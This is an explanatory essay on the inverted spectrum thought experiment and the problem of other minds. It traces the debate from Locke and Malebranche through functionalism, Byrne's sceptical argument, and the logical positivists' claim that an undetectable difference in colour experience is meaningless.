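# Do others see colours and feel sensations as you do? The inverted spectrum, other minds and whether experience can be compared by experiment

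## What does it mean to ask whether your red is my red?

In the inverted spectrum thought experiment, two people look at the same things, use the same colour words and make the same choices, yet a ripe tomato gives one of them the colour experience that grass gives the other. Philosophers have used the case since the seventeenth century to ask whether anyone can know what another person's experience is like, and since the 1970s to argue against theories of what a mind is. The question also matters to vision scientists, because people who pass the standard tests of colour vision still differ somewhat in which lights look which colour to them. Similar questions arise about sounds, tastes and pains, but almost all of the literature is about colour. The central dispute is whether any observation could reveal such a difference between two people and, if none could, whether the difference exists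 at all.

### Locke's violet and marigold

The best-known version comes from the English philosopher John Locke, who imagined in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that a violet might produce in one man's mind the sensation that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Alex Byrne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, credits Locke with what appears to be the first explicit statement of the case.

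In this story, the flowers and the light that comes from them stay the same, and only the sensations are exchanged. A child who has had the exchanged sensations from birth sees adults point at violets and say "blue", so the child attaches the word to the sensation violets give, which is the one other people get from marigolds. Because that sensation comes with every violet and never with a marigold, the child can tell the two flowers apart and fetch the right one when asked. Locke thought of colour sensations as marks by which people distinguish things, and a mark is enough for that as long as it is regular.

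Locke added that the difference "could never be known", because one man's mind cannot enter another's body to perceive how things appear through its organs. Someone could compare the two sensations only by having both, and each man has only his own.

Locke had a narrower purpose than most philosophers who now cite him. In a chapter on true and false ideas (he used "idea" for sensations, among other things), he was arguing that neither man's idea of the violet would be false. He did not think that such swaps happen. He was "very apt to think" that the sensations an object produces in different people are "most commonly very near and undiscernibly alike". He said there were many reasons for this opinion but gave none, because they lay outside his business and he thought the contrary view would be of little use even if someone proved it. Byrne, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry,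 calls the omission regrettable because it is not at all clear what the reasons would have been.

The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche described a similar case before Locke did. In *The Search After Truth*, he mentioned people who see certain objects as yellow with one eye and as green or blue with the other. He then imagined someone born with both eyes disposed to see as blue what the rest of us call green. That person would always have heard the colour called green, would call it green too, and would believe that everyone saw it the same way. According to Allen's *Locke and the Nature of Ideas*, Malebranche added this example to the 1678 edition, which Locke owned. Allen also found a similar case a few years earlier in the work of the physicist Jacques Rohault, who had tired out his right eye by watching a battle through a perspective glass for more than twelve hours. Afterwards,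 yellow things looked different through that eye than through the left. Rohault guessed that some people might be born with both eyes in the condition of his right one.

Malebranche thought such differences were more common than Locke did. Sense organs vary from person to person, like the rest of the body, so he thought it would take remarkable luck for everybody to get the same sensation from the same object. He made an exception for black and white, but doubted that many people had exactly the same sensation of red, yellow or blue.

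His critic Antoine Arnauld held that a systematic exchange was impossible. He thought a colour sensation represents, in a confused way, how the small parts of a surface are arranged, and is too closely connected with the surface for sensations to be swapped while the surfaces stay the same. Allen reads Locke as siding with neither Frenchman, since colour sensations would serve to tell things apart whichever of them was right. Allen also stresses the "if" with which Locke introduces the violet. Locke may have meant only the weaker claim that nobody can rule out a swap, rather than that one could really occur, and the difference between these claims has caused trouble ever since.

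### Qualia, and two different doubts about them

Modern writers put the question in terms of qualia (singular: quale), the felt characters of experiences. Byrne introduces the word with patches of vermilion, crimson and turquoise. What it is like to see the crimson patch differs from what it is like to see either of the others, so the experience of crimson has a quale that the other two lack. Because crimson and vermilion are both reds, the experiences of them also share a more general quale, which is absent from the experience of turquoise but present in experiences of blood, strawberries and fire engines.

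The colour words in this explanation point to a quale without defining it. Byrne compares this to introducing the name "Eugene Cernan" by saying that he was the last man to walk on the moon. The description identifies Cernan, but he would have been the same man if he had never gone there. Similarly, we can identify a quale as the one that crimson things give someone, and leave open whether they give it to everyone. If "the quale of crimson" meant "whatever crimson things produce in a person", the inverted spectrum would be a contradiction.

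Some philosophers use "qualia" in a stronger sense. Frank Jackson used it for features of the mind that no amount of physical information includes. Daniel Dennett took it to mean something private and indescribable, and denied that any such thing existed. The patches don't commit anyone to either position. Kind's encyclopedia article *Qualia* (2026) also treats the neutral sense as the usual one today, with stubbing a toe and sipping fresh coffee as examples. A person can agree that coffee has a taste and still think the taste is wholly physical.

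Two doubts about other people are easily confused. The first is whether they have experiences at all, which philosophers illustrate with zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but with no experience. The second is about which experiences people have, assuming that everyone has some. The inverted spectrum raises the second doubt, because a person whose colours were inverted would still have an experience when looking at a tomato.

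Byrne gives an argument for doubting that we know which experiences other people have. One hypothesis is that other people, looking at ripe tomatoes, have the quale I have when I look at tomatoes. Another is that they have the quale I have when I look at grass. What people say and do fits both equally well. If nothing else favours the first hypothesis, I do not know that it is true. The American philosopher Ned Block accepts this conclusion and says that we do not know whether inversion occurs. A parallel argument about beliefs would fail, because what people say and do is very good evidence of what they believe. The argument's weak point, if it has one, is the assumption that only behaviour counts as evidence, since other people also have eyes and brains much like one's own.

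### How colours are arranged

People with ordinary colour vision have three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells in the retina that serve daylight vision. One type responds most strongly to long wavelengths, another to medium and the third to short, though their ranges overlap considerably. No cone can distinguish colours on its own, because a dim light at the wavelength it absorbs best and a brighter light at another wavelength can produce the same response. The visual system distinguishes colours by comparing the responses of the three types.

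The colours people see also vary in three ways, though these do not correspond one to one with the cones. Hue distinguishes red from yellow or blue. Saturation is how vivid the hue is, so pastels have little and greys have none. Lightness runs from black to white. All the colours together fill a solid if lightness increases up a vertical axis, hue is the direction around the axis and saturation is the distance from it. An arrangement of this kind, in which the distance between two colours represents how different they look, is called a colour space.

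The hues can be arranged in a circle. In the Natural Color System, one standard version, yellow, red, blue and green sit at the quarter points. These four are called the unique hues because each has a shade that looks unmixed. One shade of green, for example, looks neither yellowish nor bluish, whereas every orange looks both reddish and yellowish, and every purple looks both reddish and bluish. The unique hues also form two opponent pairs, red with green and blue with yellow, and nothing looks reddish green or bluish yellow.

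The term "inverted spectrum" is therefore a little misleading. Reversing the spectrum would swap red with violet but leave green in place, and it would not apply to the many purples that are not in the spectrum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* gives a 1972 paper by Block and Jerry Fodor as an early source for the term, although the American philosopher C. I. Lewis had already supposed in 1929 that his whole spectrum might be the reverse of his reader's.

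Philosophers usually imagine the inversion as a half turn of the hue circle. By convention, the person with ordinary experiences is called Nonvert and the other is called Invert. If we number the circle in degrees, with yellow at 0, red at 90, blue at 180 and green at 270, then a thing of hue *h* gives Invert the quale that a thing of hue *h* + 180° gives Nonvert, subtracting 360° if the sum exceeds a full turn. The angles for grass and the tomato below are rough illustrations.

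| Object | Its hue | Hue whose quale Invert has | What both people call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0°, yellow | 180°, blue | yellow |
| Clear sky | 180°, blue | 0°, yellow | blue |
| Grass | 300°, yellowish green | 120°, bluish red | green |
| Tomato | 80°, slightly yellowish red | 260°, slightly bluish green | red |

A half turn moves every hue by the same amount, so the distances between hues survive. Grass and bananas are 60 degrees apart before the turn and 60 degrees apart after it, and Invert finds them exactly as alike as Nonvert does. Unique hues land on unique hues, and opponents on opponents. An eighth of a turn would give the game away. It could take pure red to orange, and then Invert, asked whether a pure red sample looked mixed with anything, would say that it did. (The full colour solid is less regular than the circle, which makes even the half turn harder to hide.)

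Locke's exchange of violet and marigold looks like part of such a rotation, though he never said what colour sensations the leaves would give.

Saying that Invert gets from a banana the quale Nonvert gets from blue things leaves open whether the banana looks blue or yellow to Invert. The more natural wording is that it looks blue, and Ross's handbook chapter *Spectrum Inversion* introduces the case this way, with a strawberry that Invert experiences as green. Byrne avoids that wording. Some philosophers conclude that bananas look yellow to Invert, by way of an unusual quale, because Invert has called them yellow since childhood, reliably and in agreement with everyone else. On that view, neither person is under an illusion.

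### Small shifts, and changes within one person

Nobody knows of a real case in which two people's colour experiences are fully exchanged, but smaller differences are more plausible. Byrne imagines a row of five patches running from yellowish green to bluish green. When Smith looks at the third patch, he may have the quale that Jones has when she looks at the fourth, and when he looks at the fourth, he may have the one she gets from the fifth. Philosophers call this a shifted spectrum. The lens of the eye and the pigments in the cones vary from person to person, and vision scientists have measured sizeable differences in which light people pick as unique green. Malebranche doubted that many people have exactly the same sensation of red, which is closer to a shifted spectrum than to Locke's swap.

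Shifted spectra do show up in behaviour. If Smith and Jones are asked to pick the green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, they will choose different patches. But this shows only that they disagree about the patches. To conclude that Smith's patch looks to Smith the way Jones's looks to Jones, we have to assume that "neither yellowish nor bluish" goes with the same quale in both, and that it makes sense to compare qualia between people.

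Comparisons of experience can be interpersonal, between two people, or intrapersonal, between one person's experiences at different times. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who announces one day that everything red looks blue and everything blue looks red, and who remarks on how cold the glowing coals look and how warm the sky. This person remembers how things used to look and can describe the change in words whose meaning nobody has reason to question. Rohault could compare even more directly, by closing one eye and then the other, but he was guessing when he moved from his own two eyes to other people's. Some philosophers think that only comparisons within one person have any meaning.

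### How well hidden could a difference be?

"No test could ever tell" can mean several things, depending on how much alike Invert and Nonvert are supposed to be.

Two people whose colour experiences are inverted relative to each other might be alike in behaviour, including everything they say, sort and discriminate, and everything they would do in tests that nobody has thought of yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes count an inversion as behaviourally detectable if it would make any difference to what a person is disposed to do, however slight and however unlikely anyone is to notice. No interview, colour-matching task or reaction-time experiment could therefore detect an inversion between two people who were alike in this sense, but an examination of the eyes and brain might. Locke's own case is of this sort, since he attributed the swap to "the different Structure of our Organs".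 An anatomist might well find that difference in structure, but to show which sensation went with which organ, the anatomist would also need what philosophers of science call a bridge principle, an assumption that links something measurable to the character of an experience.

The two people might instead be functional duplicates, with inner states that have the same causal relations to inputs, to outputs and to one another. Kind's example is pain, which is caused by injury, brings on distress and a wish for relief, and makes people cry out and pull away. Two people are functionally alike if the whole network of such causes and effects is the same in both. A study that traced only which inner states lead to which others could not detect a difference between functional duplicates. A study of what those states are made of still could, because different cells or different chemistry might play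 the same causal role. Ross reports that Block and the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker both think inversion could be discovered in this way. If inversion between functional duplicates is possible, then functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, is false or at least leaves out qualia. Inversion between people alike only in behaviour would not count against functionalism.

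Finally, they might be alike in every physical respect and still see colours differently. This is the most extreme supposition, because physical duplicates are also functional duplicates, and functional duplicates behave alike, but neither relation holds in reverse. It also has the fewest supporters. If it is possible, physicalism (the view that everything about the mind is physical) is false, and many philosophers who use the inverted spectrum against functionalism do not go on to reject physicalism. The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke went further and called the hypothesis "spurious".

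Ross describes how such a case might seem to arise. A surgeon swaps a volunteer's colours and years later finds that the brain has reversed the change by itself, yet the volunteer insists that red things still look the way green things used to. Speech has physical causes, so something in the brain must be producing this complaint, and it was not there before the operation. The brain therefore matches its original state at most in the parts that deal with colour, which makes the case less extreme than it sounds. If two people were alike in every physical respect, neither would complain of anything the other did not, and no scan or dissection could reveal a difference in how they experienced colour.

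## How do we know that other people have experiences at all?

When we ask whether someone else's colour spectrum is inverted, we assume that they have some experience when they look at a tomato and doubt only which one. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this assumption. Alec Hyslop writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005) that many solutions have been proposed and none has majority support. Some of them, even if they work, would show only that other people feel something, and would not settle whether a tomato gives them the same quale it gives me.

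The problem starts from a difference between how I know about my own experiences and how I know about other people's. When I have toothache, I know it directly, without working it out from evidence, but I can only judge whether someone else has toothache by what they say and do. Telepathy would not remove this difference. If I were plugged in to your toothache, I would know directly that I was feeling a pain, but not that you were feeling it too. The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* records that the British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought telepathy "no better than the telephone" in this respect. Hyslop adds that lacking direct knowledge of other minds does not mean lacking knowledge of them.

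The sceptic wonders whether everyone else might be an automaton that talks and winces as people do but feels nothing, which is a deeper doubt than whether we have misjudged a friend's mood. In the extreme version, other people are zombies with brains just like ours. Gomes (2011), in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, considers whether such doubts are specific to minds. I might also be hallucinating the furniture, or the world might have begun five minutes ago with all my memories in place, so perhaps a general reply to scepticism would answer the doubt about other minds too. Ayer saw one difference between doubts about the past and doubts about other minds, which is that I could have been born early enough to witness a past event but could not have been somebody else.

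### The argument from analogy

The traditional answer comes from John Stuart Mill, who asked in 1865 what entitled him to believe that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had sensations and thoughts. He answered that other people have bodies like his, and he knew from his own case that feelings depend on having such a body. They also behave like him, and he knew that feelings caused such behaviour in his own case. When I burn my hand it hurts and I cry out, so when you burn your hand and cry out, I infer that it hurts you.

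Critics complained that this generalises from one person. Sober, in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), gives an example: my owning a purple bow tie is no reason to think that other people own one. Ayer had already replied that each of us has observed feelings and behaviour together many times, so the generalisation rests on many cases. Hyslop and Frank Jackson answered him in 1972 that some of what I do involves no feeling, so my observations support only the conclusion that human behaviour often goes with feeling. That could be true even if some of the bodies around me never felt anything. To conclude that each person has feelings, I must still generalise from one person.

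Hyslop and Jackson still defended the argument, because one case can be enough if it establishes a causal link. Hyslop later argued that the link must run from brain states to feelings. Your cry might have had a cause other than pain, since similar effects can have different causes. But similar causes have similar effects, so if a certain state of my brain makes me feel pain, a similar state of yours should make you feel pain too. Critics had also objected that nobody could check Mill's conclusion. Hyslop and Jackson replied that nobody could refute it either, and thought the two facts cancelled out.

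Sober defends the inference by way of probability. Imagine two urns of coloured balls. If somebody filled them independently, a thousand balls from one urn are no evidence about the other. If somebody filled both from the same vat, a single green ball may be good evidence that the other urn has green balls too. What counts is how closely one person's mind correlates with another's, and the number of observations is beside the point. Two minds might correlate because of a common cause, such as ancestors who passed the same mechanism on to both. Let M be the mental state behind my crying out, and let A be some other inner state that would produce the same cry. If people inherit such states, and a few weak assumptions hold about how lineages evolve, then

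Pr(I have M | you have M) > Pr(I have M | you have A).

My having M is more probable if you have M than if you have A, so my having it is evidence that you do. Sober admits that the inequality does not show how strong the evidence is. He also allows that we may need at least tentative opinions about which other people have M before we can judge whether it is heritable. This does not undermine his argument, because he is asking whether my own case should add anything to what I already believe about others. The argument would not persuade a sceptic who began with no opinions about other minds.

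### Minds as the best explanation

In 1984 Robert Pargetter proposed an argument that would not depend on one's own case. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons explain what they do see, and Pargetter thought we can justify our belief in other minds in the same way. *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* (Stemmer, 1987) recounts Pargetter's example of a man with a deep, bleeding cut in one hand, who clutches the hand, looks pale and tense, groans and says that it hurts. According to Pargetter, the best explanation is that the man is in pain, and that his pain is much the same as ours in similar circumstances.

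Other explanations are possible. God might be working people like puppets, I might be the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, or other people's mental states might be entirely different in nature from mine. Pargetter found all these implausible. David Chalmers, although well known for arguing that zombies are conceivable, thinks this kind of inference is about as good a solution as we are going to get.

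Stemmer objected that the behaviour has a simpler explanation. Severing certain nerve pathways often makes an injured person groan less, so we have to accept that some state of the nervous system lies between the injury and the groan. Pargetter's explanation therefore uses two hidden states when one would be enough. If we remove the mental state and say that the neural state causes the clutching, the groaning and the words "I am in pain", we predict the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, and this explanation would be equally true of a zombie.

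But Stemmer applied the argument to himself as well as to other people, and held that when he was in pain he was merely in a particular neural state. This could mean that pain is a neural state, in which case the man with the cut hand is in that state and so is in pain. It could also mean that there are no pains, but then I have none either, and anyone with a toothache has reason to doubt the premises. A sceptic about other people has to claim instead that I have a pain as well as the neural state, while other people have only the neural state. Pargetter could call that implausible only because it would make me an odd exception, and he had hoped to leave my own case out of the argument.

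Andrew Melnyk argued in 1994 that inferring other people's experiences as the best explanation of their behaviour requires us to draw on our own experience. Hyslop, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates why. From an injured man's behaviour we might infer an inner state that injury causes and that makes people groan, but his behaviour doesn't show that the state hurts. We know that it hurts because we have been in pain ourselves. The inference to the best explanation therefore probably needs some help from analogy, and many who now defend the argument from analogy combine the two.

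### Behaviour as a criterion

Norman Malcolm, an American follower of Ludwig Wittgenstein, rejected Mill's starting assumption that each of us learns what a feeling is from our own case. Wittgenstein had remarked that it is "none too easy a thing" to imagine someone else's pain on the model of one's own, because I have to imagine a pain that I do not feel on the model of one that I do. If Malcolm was right, someone who had learned what pain is only from their own case could not even wonder whether others were in pain. Gomes examines two standard ways of supporting this claim and finds that both rely on the controversial assumption that what a word means is linked to how we find out whether it applies. Without that assumption, neither gives the claim much support.

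Malcolm proposed instead that behaviour is a criterion of mental states. Wittgenstein contrasted criteria with symptoms. A symptom is something that people have found to accompany a condition, whereas a criterion is part of how we use the word for it. To take a common example, anyone who has the concept of an itch already knows that itches make people want to scratch, so scratching is evidence of an itch, and nobody had to discover this by comparing a sample of itches with a sample of scratches. The link is looser than in behaviourism, which holds that an itch is just scratching or a disposition to scratch. A follower of Malcolm can allow that people sometimes scratch without itching.

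If people can groan without being in pain, as this view concedes, then the rules for using the word "pain" cannot guarantee that the person groaning in front of me is in pain. In 1965, Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor agreed with the Wittgensteinians that children do not learn words for feelings by looking inward. But they argued that the Wittgensteinians had overlooked the possibility that children might learn these words as part of a way of explaining what people do, much as physicists detect particles that they cannot observe directly.

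The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to the sceptic. Crispin Wright concedes that further evidence could prove us wrong, but holds that when someone groans and nothing we know suggests pretence, it is reasonable to say that the person is in pain. John McDowell wanted a stronger reply. In his view, only a groan that really expresses pain satisfies the criterion for pain, so whenever a groan satisfies it, the person is in pain. A pretended groan only seems to satisfy the criterion, even if we cannot tell which kind we have heard.

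### Seeing how someone feels

McDowell's view is one version of the idea that we perceive other people's feelings without having to infer them. Nathalie Duddington had defended this idea in a 1919 paper, and the Aristotelian Society's *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others’ Minds* (2025) collects its main passages. She held that we know other minds as directly as we know physical things. A two-year-old understands that her mother is angry. If Mill were right, the child would already have noticed how her own voice sounds when she is angry and compared it with her mother's, which Duddington thought ridiculous. Mill could reply that he was asking what justifies the belief, not how children come by it.

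The perceptual view fits everyday life better than its rivals. Richard Moran complains that treating our relations with other people as resting on a very probable inference distorts them. But the perceptual view must account for pretence, since an actor's anger can look exactly like real anger. McDowell answers that our ability to perceive anger is fallible, like all our perceptual abilities, but that when it works we perceive a genuine expression of anger and not a neutral movement of the face. Hyslop finds such answers unsatisfactory, because a person who sees genuine anger may still not see that it is genuine.

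Fred Dretske made a weaker claim. He agreed that nobody sees another person's anger, but thought that a woman can see that her husband is angry, much as she can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. She can do this if he would not look that way unless he were angry. Dretske thought that she presupposes, rather than knows, that her husband has a mind. His account therefore explains how we tell anger from joy in other people if they have feelings, but it does not answer the sceptic who doubts that they do.

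### Do others have my red?

Duddington wrote that we are directly aware that the people we meet in the street are not walking mannequins, but that we "hardly see more than this". Someone who accepts that other people have experiences can still doubt that ripe tomatoes give them the same quale as me. Byrne's argument for this doubt, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has three premises. In them, "others have my red" means that ripe tomatoes give other people the quale they give me, and "others have my green" means that ripe tomatoes give other people the quale I get from grass.

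1. What other people do and say does not favour "others have my red" over "others have my green".
2. Nothing else that I have to go on favours it either.
3. If my evidence does not favour "others have my red", I do not know that it is true.
4. So I do not know that others have my red.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who claims to know has to reject one of them.

Sober's account of evidence makes the first premise more exact. An observation favours one hypothesis over a rival if the observation is more probable given that hypothesis than given the rival. If a swap of qualia leaves all behaviour as it was, then

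Pr(behaviour | others have my red) = Pr(behaviour | others have my green).

Suppose I start out thinking that other people are nine times as likely to see red things as I see red than as I see green. After a lifetime of conversation, I should still think it nine times as likely. Those odds must therefore rest on something other than behaviour, and the second premise is that there is nothing else for them to rest on.

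Representationalists reject the first premise because they hold that having this quale is the same as having something look red to you, and people can tell us that tomatoes look red to them. Work by David Papineau and Christopher Hill suggests a way to reject the second premise, since the biological similarity between people may be evidence that their experiences are similar. The logical positivists would have refused to choose between the hypotheses, because they held that a difference nobody can verify is meaningless.

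Byrne names nobody who rejects the third premise, but Dretske's approach suggests a way to do it. If a wife can know that her husband is angry because he would not look that way unless he were, perhaps I can know that you see red as I do because people would not talk about tomatoes as you do unless they saw red that way. But that is true only if there are no people with inverted spectra around, which is what we were trying to find out.

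Block (1990) accepts the conclusion in *Inverted Earth*, writing that "we simply do not know whether spectrum inversion obtains or not". This does not commit him to thinking that inversion is common or even likely.

### Why an answer to one question can leave the other open

In Pargetter's inference, we identify a mental state by what it explains. A driver stops at a red light partly because it gives her a different experience from a green light. Invert stops for the same reason, but with the two qualia swapped. Pargetter would say that we lose the best explanation of the stopping if Invert has no colour experience, but the explanation is just as good if Invert has the opposite experience. Pargetter could still argue that it is simpler to suppose everyone is alike, but Malebranche doubted this because people's sense organs vary.

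Criteria do not help either, because Invert satisfies every criterion for seeing red. Someone who agrees with Malcolm may conclude that Invert sees red and that there is nothing more to ask. But anyone who still wonders what red looks like to Invert will not find the answer in the rules for using the word "red".

In the argument from analogy, by contrast, I infer your experience from my own in a single step. If this inference works, it shows that your experience is like mine, including how red looks to you. But Sober's bow tie example is still a problem. I can sensibly infer from my own navel that other people have navels, but not from my bow tie that they have bow ties, and we can tell these cases apart because we already know a good deal about other people's bodies and clothes. We have no comparable knowledge of their qualia, so we cannot say whether my quale of red is more like the navel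 or the bow tie. With pain, we at least have people's behaviour as independent evidence that they feel something.

Some philosophers separate the two questions in principle. Sydney Shoemaker holds that inverted spectra are conceivable but zombies are not, even if a zombie is only required to function as a person does and can have a different sort of brain. On this view, anyone who functions exactly as I do must have experiences, but those experiences may differ from mine.

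The doubt about qualia does not easily extend to beliefs. Suppose you believe that tomatoes are poisonous and toadstools are good to eat, while I believe the reverse. You would avoid tomatoes, and I would soon notice. For the difference to stay hidden, your supposed belief that toadstools are good to eat would have to come from seeing people enjoy tomatoes, and it would have to make you eat tomatoes and say that they are good to eat. But then we would have no reason to call it a belief about toadstools. What a person believes depends largely on what produces the belief and what it leads the person to do, so if those are the same in two people, it is hard to see how their beliefs could still differ.

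Invert and Nonvert both believe that tomatoes are red, and each has every reason to think that the other believes it too. People can lie about their beliefs or keep them to themselves, but these are ordinary obstacles that more evidence can often overcome. A quale seems to involve something else, namely what the experience is like, though functionalists deny that this can vary independently of the role the experience plays in thought and behaviour.

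## Is a difference that no test could reveal a real difference?

Locke thought nobody could ever find out whether a violet looks the same to two people, but he assumed that it either does or does not. The logical positivists, a movement that began among philosophers and scientists in Vienna in the 1920s, rejected that assumption. They held that if no possible observation could show your red to differ from mine, the sentence "your red differs from mine" has no meaning. By the same reasoning, "your red is the same as mine" has no meaning either, so they could not claim that we all see colours alike.

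### What can pass between two minds

The German logician Gottlob Frege came close to this position in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He wanted to show that numbers are objective, meaning in part that people can put facts about them into words. To separate what we can communicate from what stays private, he used an example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from projective geometry, which studies how points, lines and planes meet and ignores lengths and angles. In this geometry, exchanging points and planes in any theorem gives another theorem. For example, the theorem that any two points lie on exactly one line becomes the theorem that any two planes meet in exactly one line.

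Frege imagined two beings who can perceive only the relations studied in projective geometry. Whatever one of them pictures as a plane, the other pictures as a point. The two would agree on every theorem and would never notice the difference. They might disagree about which figures were beautiful, but Frege did not think this would prove that their pictures differed. He concluded that the word "point" has the same objective meaning for both, as long as that meaning excludes their private pictures.

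He thought colour words often work in the same way. If red light falls on snow, we say that the snow looks red but is white, so "white" here stands for a property of the snow, not a sensation. A colour-blind man can talk about red and green because he can learn from other people which things are red and which are green, or perhaps find out by a physical experiment.

Frege wrote that we "cannot know" whether one person's sensation agrees with another's, which is a weaker claim than that the question has no meaning. His example relies on a mathematical proof that exchanging points and planes turns every theorem into a theorem. In school geometry the exchange fails, because any two points lie on a line but two parallel planes never meet. Beings who could perceive parallels would therefore find out that they pictured things differently. Nobody has proved that an exchange of colours would go as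 unnoticed as the exchange in Frege's example.

C. I. Lewis made a similar argument in *Mind and the World Order* (1929), where he distinguished what the senses give us from the concepts we use to interpret it. He argued that if his spectrum were the reverse of his reader's, the two could still share all their knowledge, since they would sort and relate things in the same way. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna group, argued in his 1932 London lectures, *Form and Content*, that a speaker who describes a green leaf conveys only how its colour relates to other colours. Each listener supplies the content, which words cannot convey. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer set a comparable limit on experiments in 1999. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that behavioural methods can establish only how a person's experiences relate to one another.

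### The verification principle

Unlike Frege and Palmer, the positivists concluded that there was nothing more to ask, because of their view of what gives a sentence meaning. According to Lewis's *Experience and meaning* (1934), they required anyone who makes a statement to be able to specify what in experience would verify it, and otherwise counted the statement as meaningless. Schlick wrote in *Positivism and Realism* (1932) that a statement has a meaning "only if it makes a verifiable difference whether it is true or false".

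The principle applies only to statements about the world. "Lions either eat meat or they don't" is true whatever lions eat, and the positivists accepted such truths of logic because they give us no information about the world.

By "verifiable", Schlick meant verifiable in principle. In 1932 nobody could check whether there was a mountain 3,000 metres high on the far side of the moon, but anyone could say what an observer there would have to see, so the statement had meaning. He contrasted this with the claim that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any effect on anything. Schlick concluded that this claim communicates nothing, because nothing would be different without the nucleus.

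Rudolf Carnap had already given more exact definitions in *The Meaning Criterion*, part of his *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928). An experience supports a statement if the statement reports that experience, or if we can infer it from such a report together with earlier experiences. A statement is testable if we can say under what conditions we would have an experience that supports it or its denial. It has factual content if we can at least conceive of and describe such an experience. "There is a three-legged table in the next room" is testable because we can go and look. "There is a certain red whose sight causes terror" is not testable, because nobody knows how to find that red, but it has factual content because we can describe what finding it would be like. Carnap required only factual content, since scientists accept conjectures they do not yet know how to test.

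Some early versions of the principle required that observation could settle a statement conclusively. But no number of observations can settle a law of nature, which also covers cases that nobody has observed. Karl Popper suggested asking instead whether observation could refute a statement, though he meant this as a test of whether it was scientific, not whether it was meaningful. Ayer, in his introduction to the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959), objected that "there are no abominable snowmen" would then pass while "there are abominable snowmen" would fail, because an unsuccessful search never proves that none exist anywhere. Ayer had set a weaker condition in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). According to an encyclopedia article also called *Logical Positivism*, he required that some possible sense experience be relevant to whether the statement is true or false.

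Applied to the inverted spectrum, the argument goes as follows.

1. A statement about the world has a meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it.
2. "Tomatoes give Invert the quale that grass gives Nonvert" is a statement about the world, since logic alone does not settle it.
3. Every possible observation would be the same whether this statement was true or false.
4. So no possible observation would count for or against it.
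5. So it has no meaning.

Ayer's weaker condition is enough for this argument, because the third step leaves no relevant observation. A critic has to reject either the principle or the claim that every possible observation would be the same.

### Schlick's green paper

Schlick defended the third step with an example. He looks at two pieces of green paper and can verify that they have the same colour because he has both experiences at once. Then he shows one piece to another person and asks whether that person sees the green as he does. The other person also calls it green, and agrees that it is yellower than the carpet, bluer than the billiard cloth and darker than the plant. But he would say all this even if he had the experience that Schlick calls red, as long as his experiences were ordered as Schlick's are. When he looks at the paper, he might even have an experience that Schlick gets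 from musical tones.

Other philosophers had noticed this and concluded that the second person very probably has the same experience. Schlick replied that they had no idea what they were calling probable. He thought that when we say two people have the same experience, we can mean only that their reactions agree. He called the further claim that their experiences are alike in quality "not false, but meaningless".

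Schlick compared this mistake with one that Einstein had corrected. Physicists knew what it meant for two events in the same place to happen at the same time, and assumed that they therefore knew what it meant for events far apart. Einstein asked how anyone would check, and they realised they needed a new definition. Schlick thought that "similar" likewise needed a new definition when we compare the experiences of two people. Ludwig Wittgenstein later made the same point when he wrote that we don't explain "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock here.

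The comparison with time is less damaging than it looks. The time of day at a place depends on the sun's position in the sky there, which explains why no place on the sun has a time of day. Nobody has given a comparable reason why one person's experience could not be like another's. Physicists also had reasons unrelated to meaning for dropping absolute simultaneity. Hendrik Lorentz's theory includes a true time that no clock could reveal, and it makes the same predictions as Einstein's. A physicist can reject this true time as superfluous without calling it meaningless.

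Schlick also considered whether someone might compare two people's sensations by linking their nervous systems. He thought this would be useless, because all the sensations compared would then belong to one mind, while the question was about two minds. He said the same about a God who has everybody's experiences.

### Joy, toothache and colour-blindness

Carnap applied his criterion to other minds in general. "A is joyful", he argued, has the same factual content as a statement about A's face, movements and words, or about how A would react under certain conditions. We feel that it means more because we imagine joy when we say it, and the only joy we can imagine is our own. Carnap compared this to saying "that bench is small" while picturing a green bench. The speaker imagines the colour, but the statement doesn't mention it. The speaker could go on to say that the bench is green, whereas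 Carnap thought that no further statement could attribute the imagined joy to A. He would presumably have said that when I say "Invert sees red", I may imagine my own quale of red, but I say nothing about whether Invert shares it.

In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer rejected the view that people share the structure of their sensations while the content stays private. He argued that if I could never observe the content of your experience, I could say nothing about it, not even that you have any. He therefore defined sameness of colour experience by how people classify colours. On this view, to call a man colour-blind is to say that he sorts some coloured things differently from most people.

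Carnap's account gives words for feelings two meanings. When I say that I have toothache, I am talking about what I feel, but when I say that you have it, I am talking about what you do and would do. If you tell me that your tooth hurts and I agree, you are talking about your pain and I am talking about your groans and your trip to the dentist, even though we seem to agree about one fact. Few people who have had toothache will believe that this is all they mean when they pity someone else who has it.

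### Meaningless, unknowable or outside science

People who say that the inverted spectrum lies outside science may mean that the question is meaningless, that it has an answer nobody can find, or that we can find the answer without science. These claims conflict, and none of them follows from the premise that no test could reveal an inversion.

Locke concluded only that nobody could know the answer, and for that it is enough that we can learn about other people's sensations only by observation. Schlick concluded that the question is meaningless, and for that he also needed the verification principle. Arnauld tried to settle the question without science, by reasoning about what colour sensations are, and representationalists think that ordinary conversation can settle it.

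If it is meaningless to ask whether people's sensations differ in ways no test could reveal, Locke and Malebranche were not really disagreeing about how alike those sensations are, whereas if the question is only unanswerable, one of them may have been right. Block's inverted spectrum argument against functionalism requires only that inversion is possible, so he doesn't need to find a case, but the argument fails if the description of inversion is meaningless.

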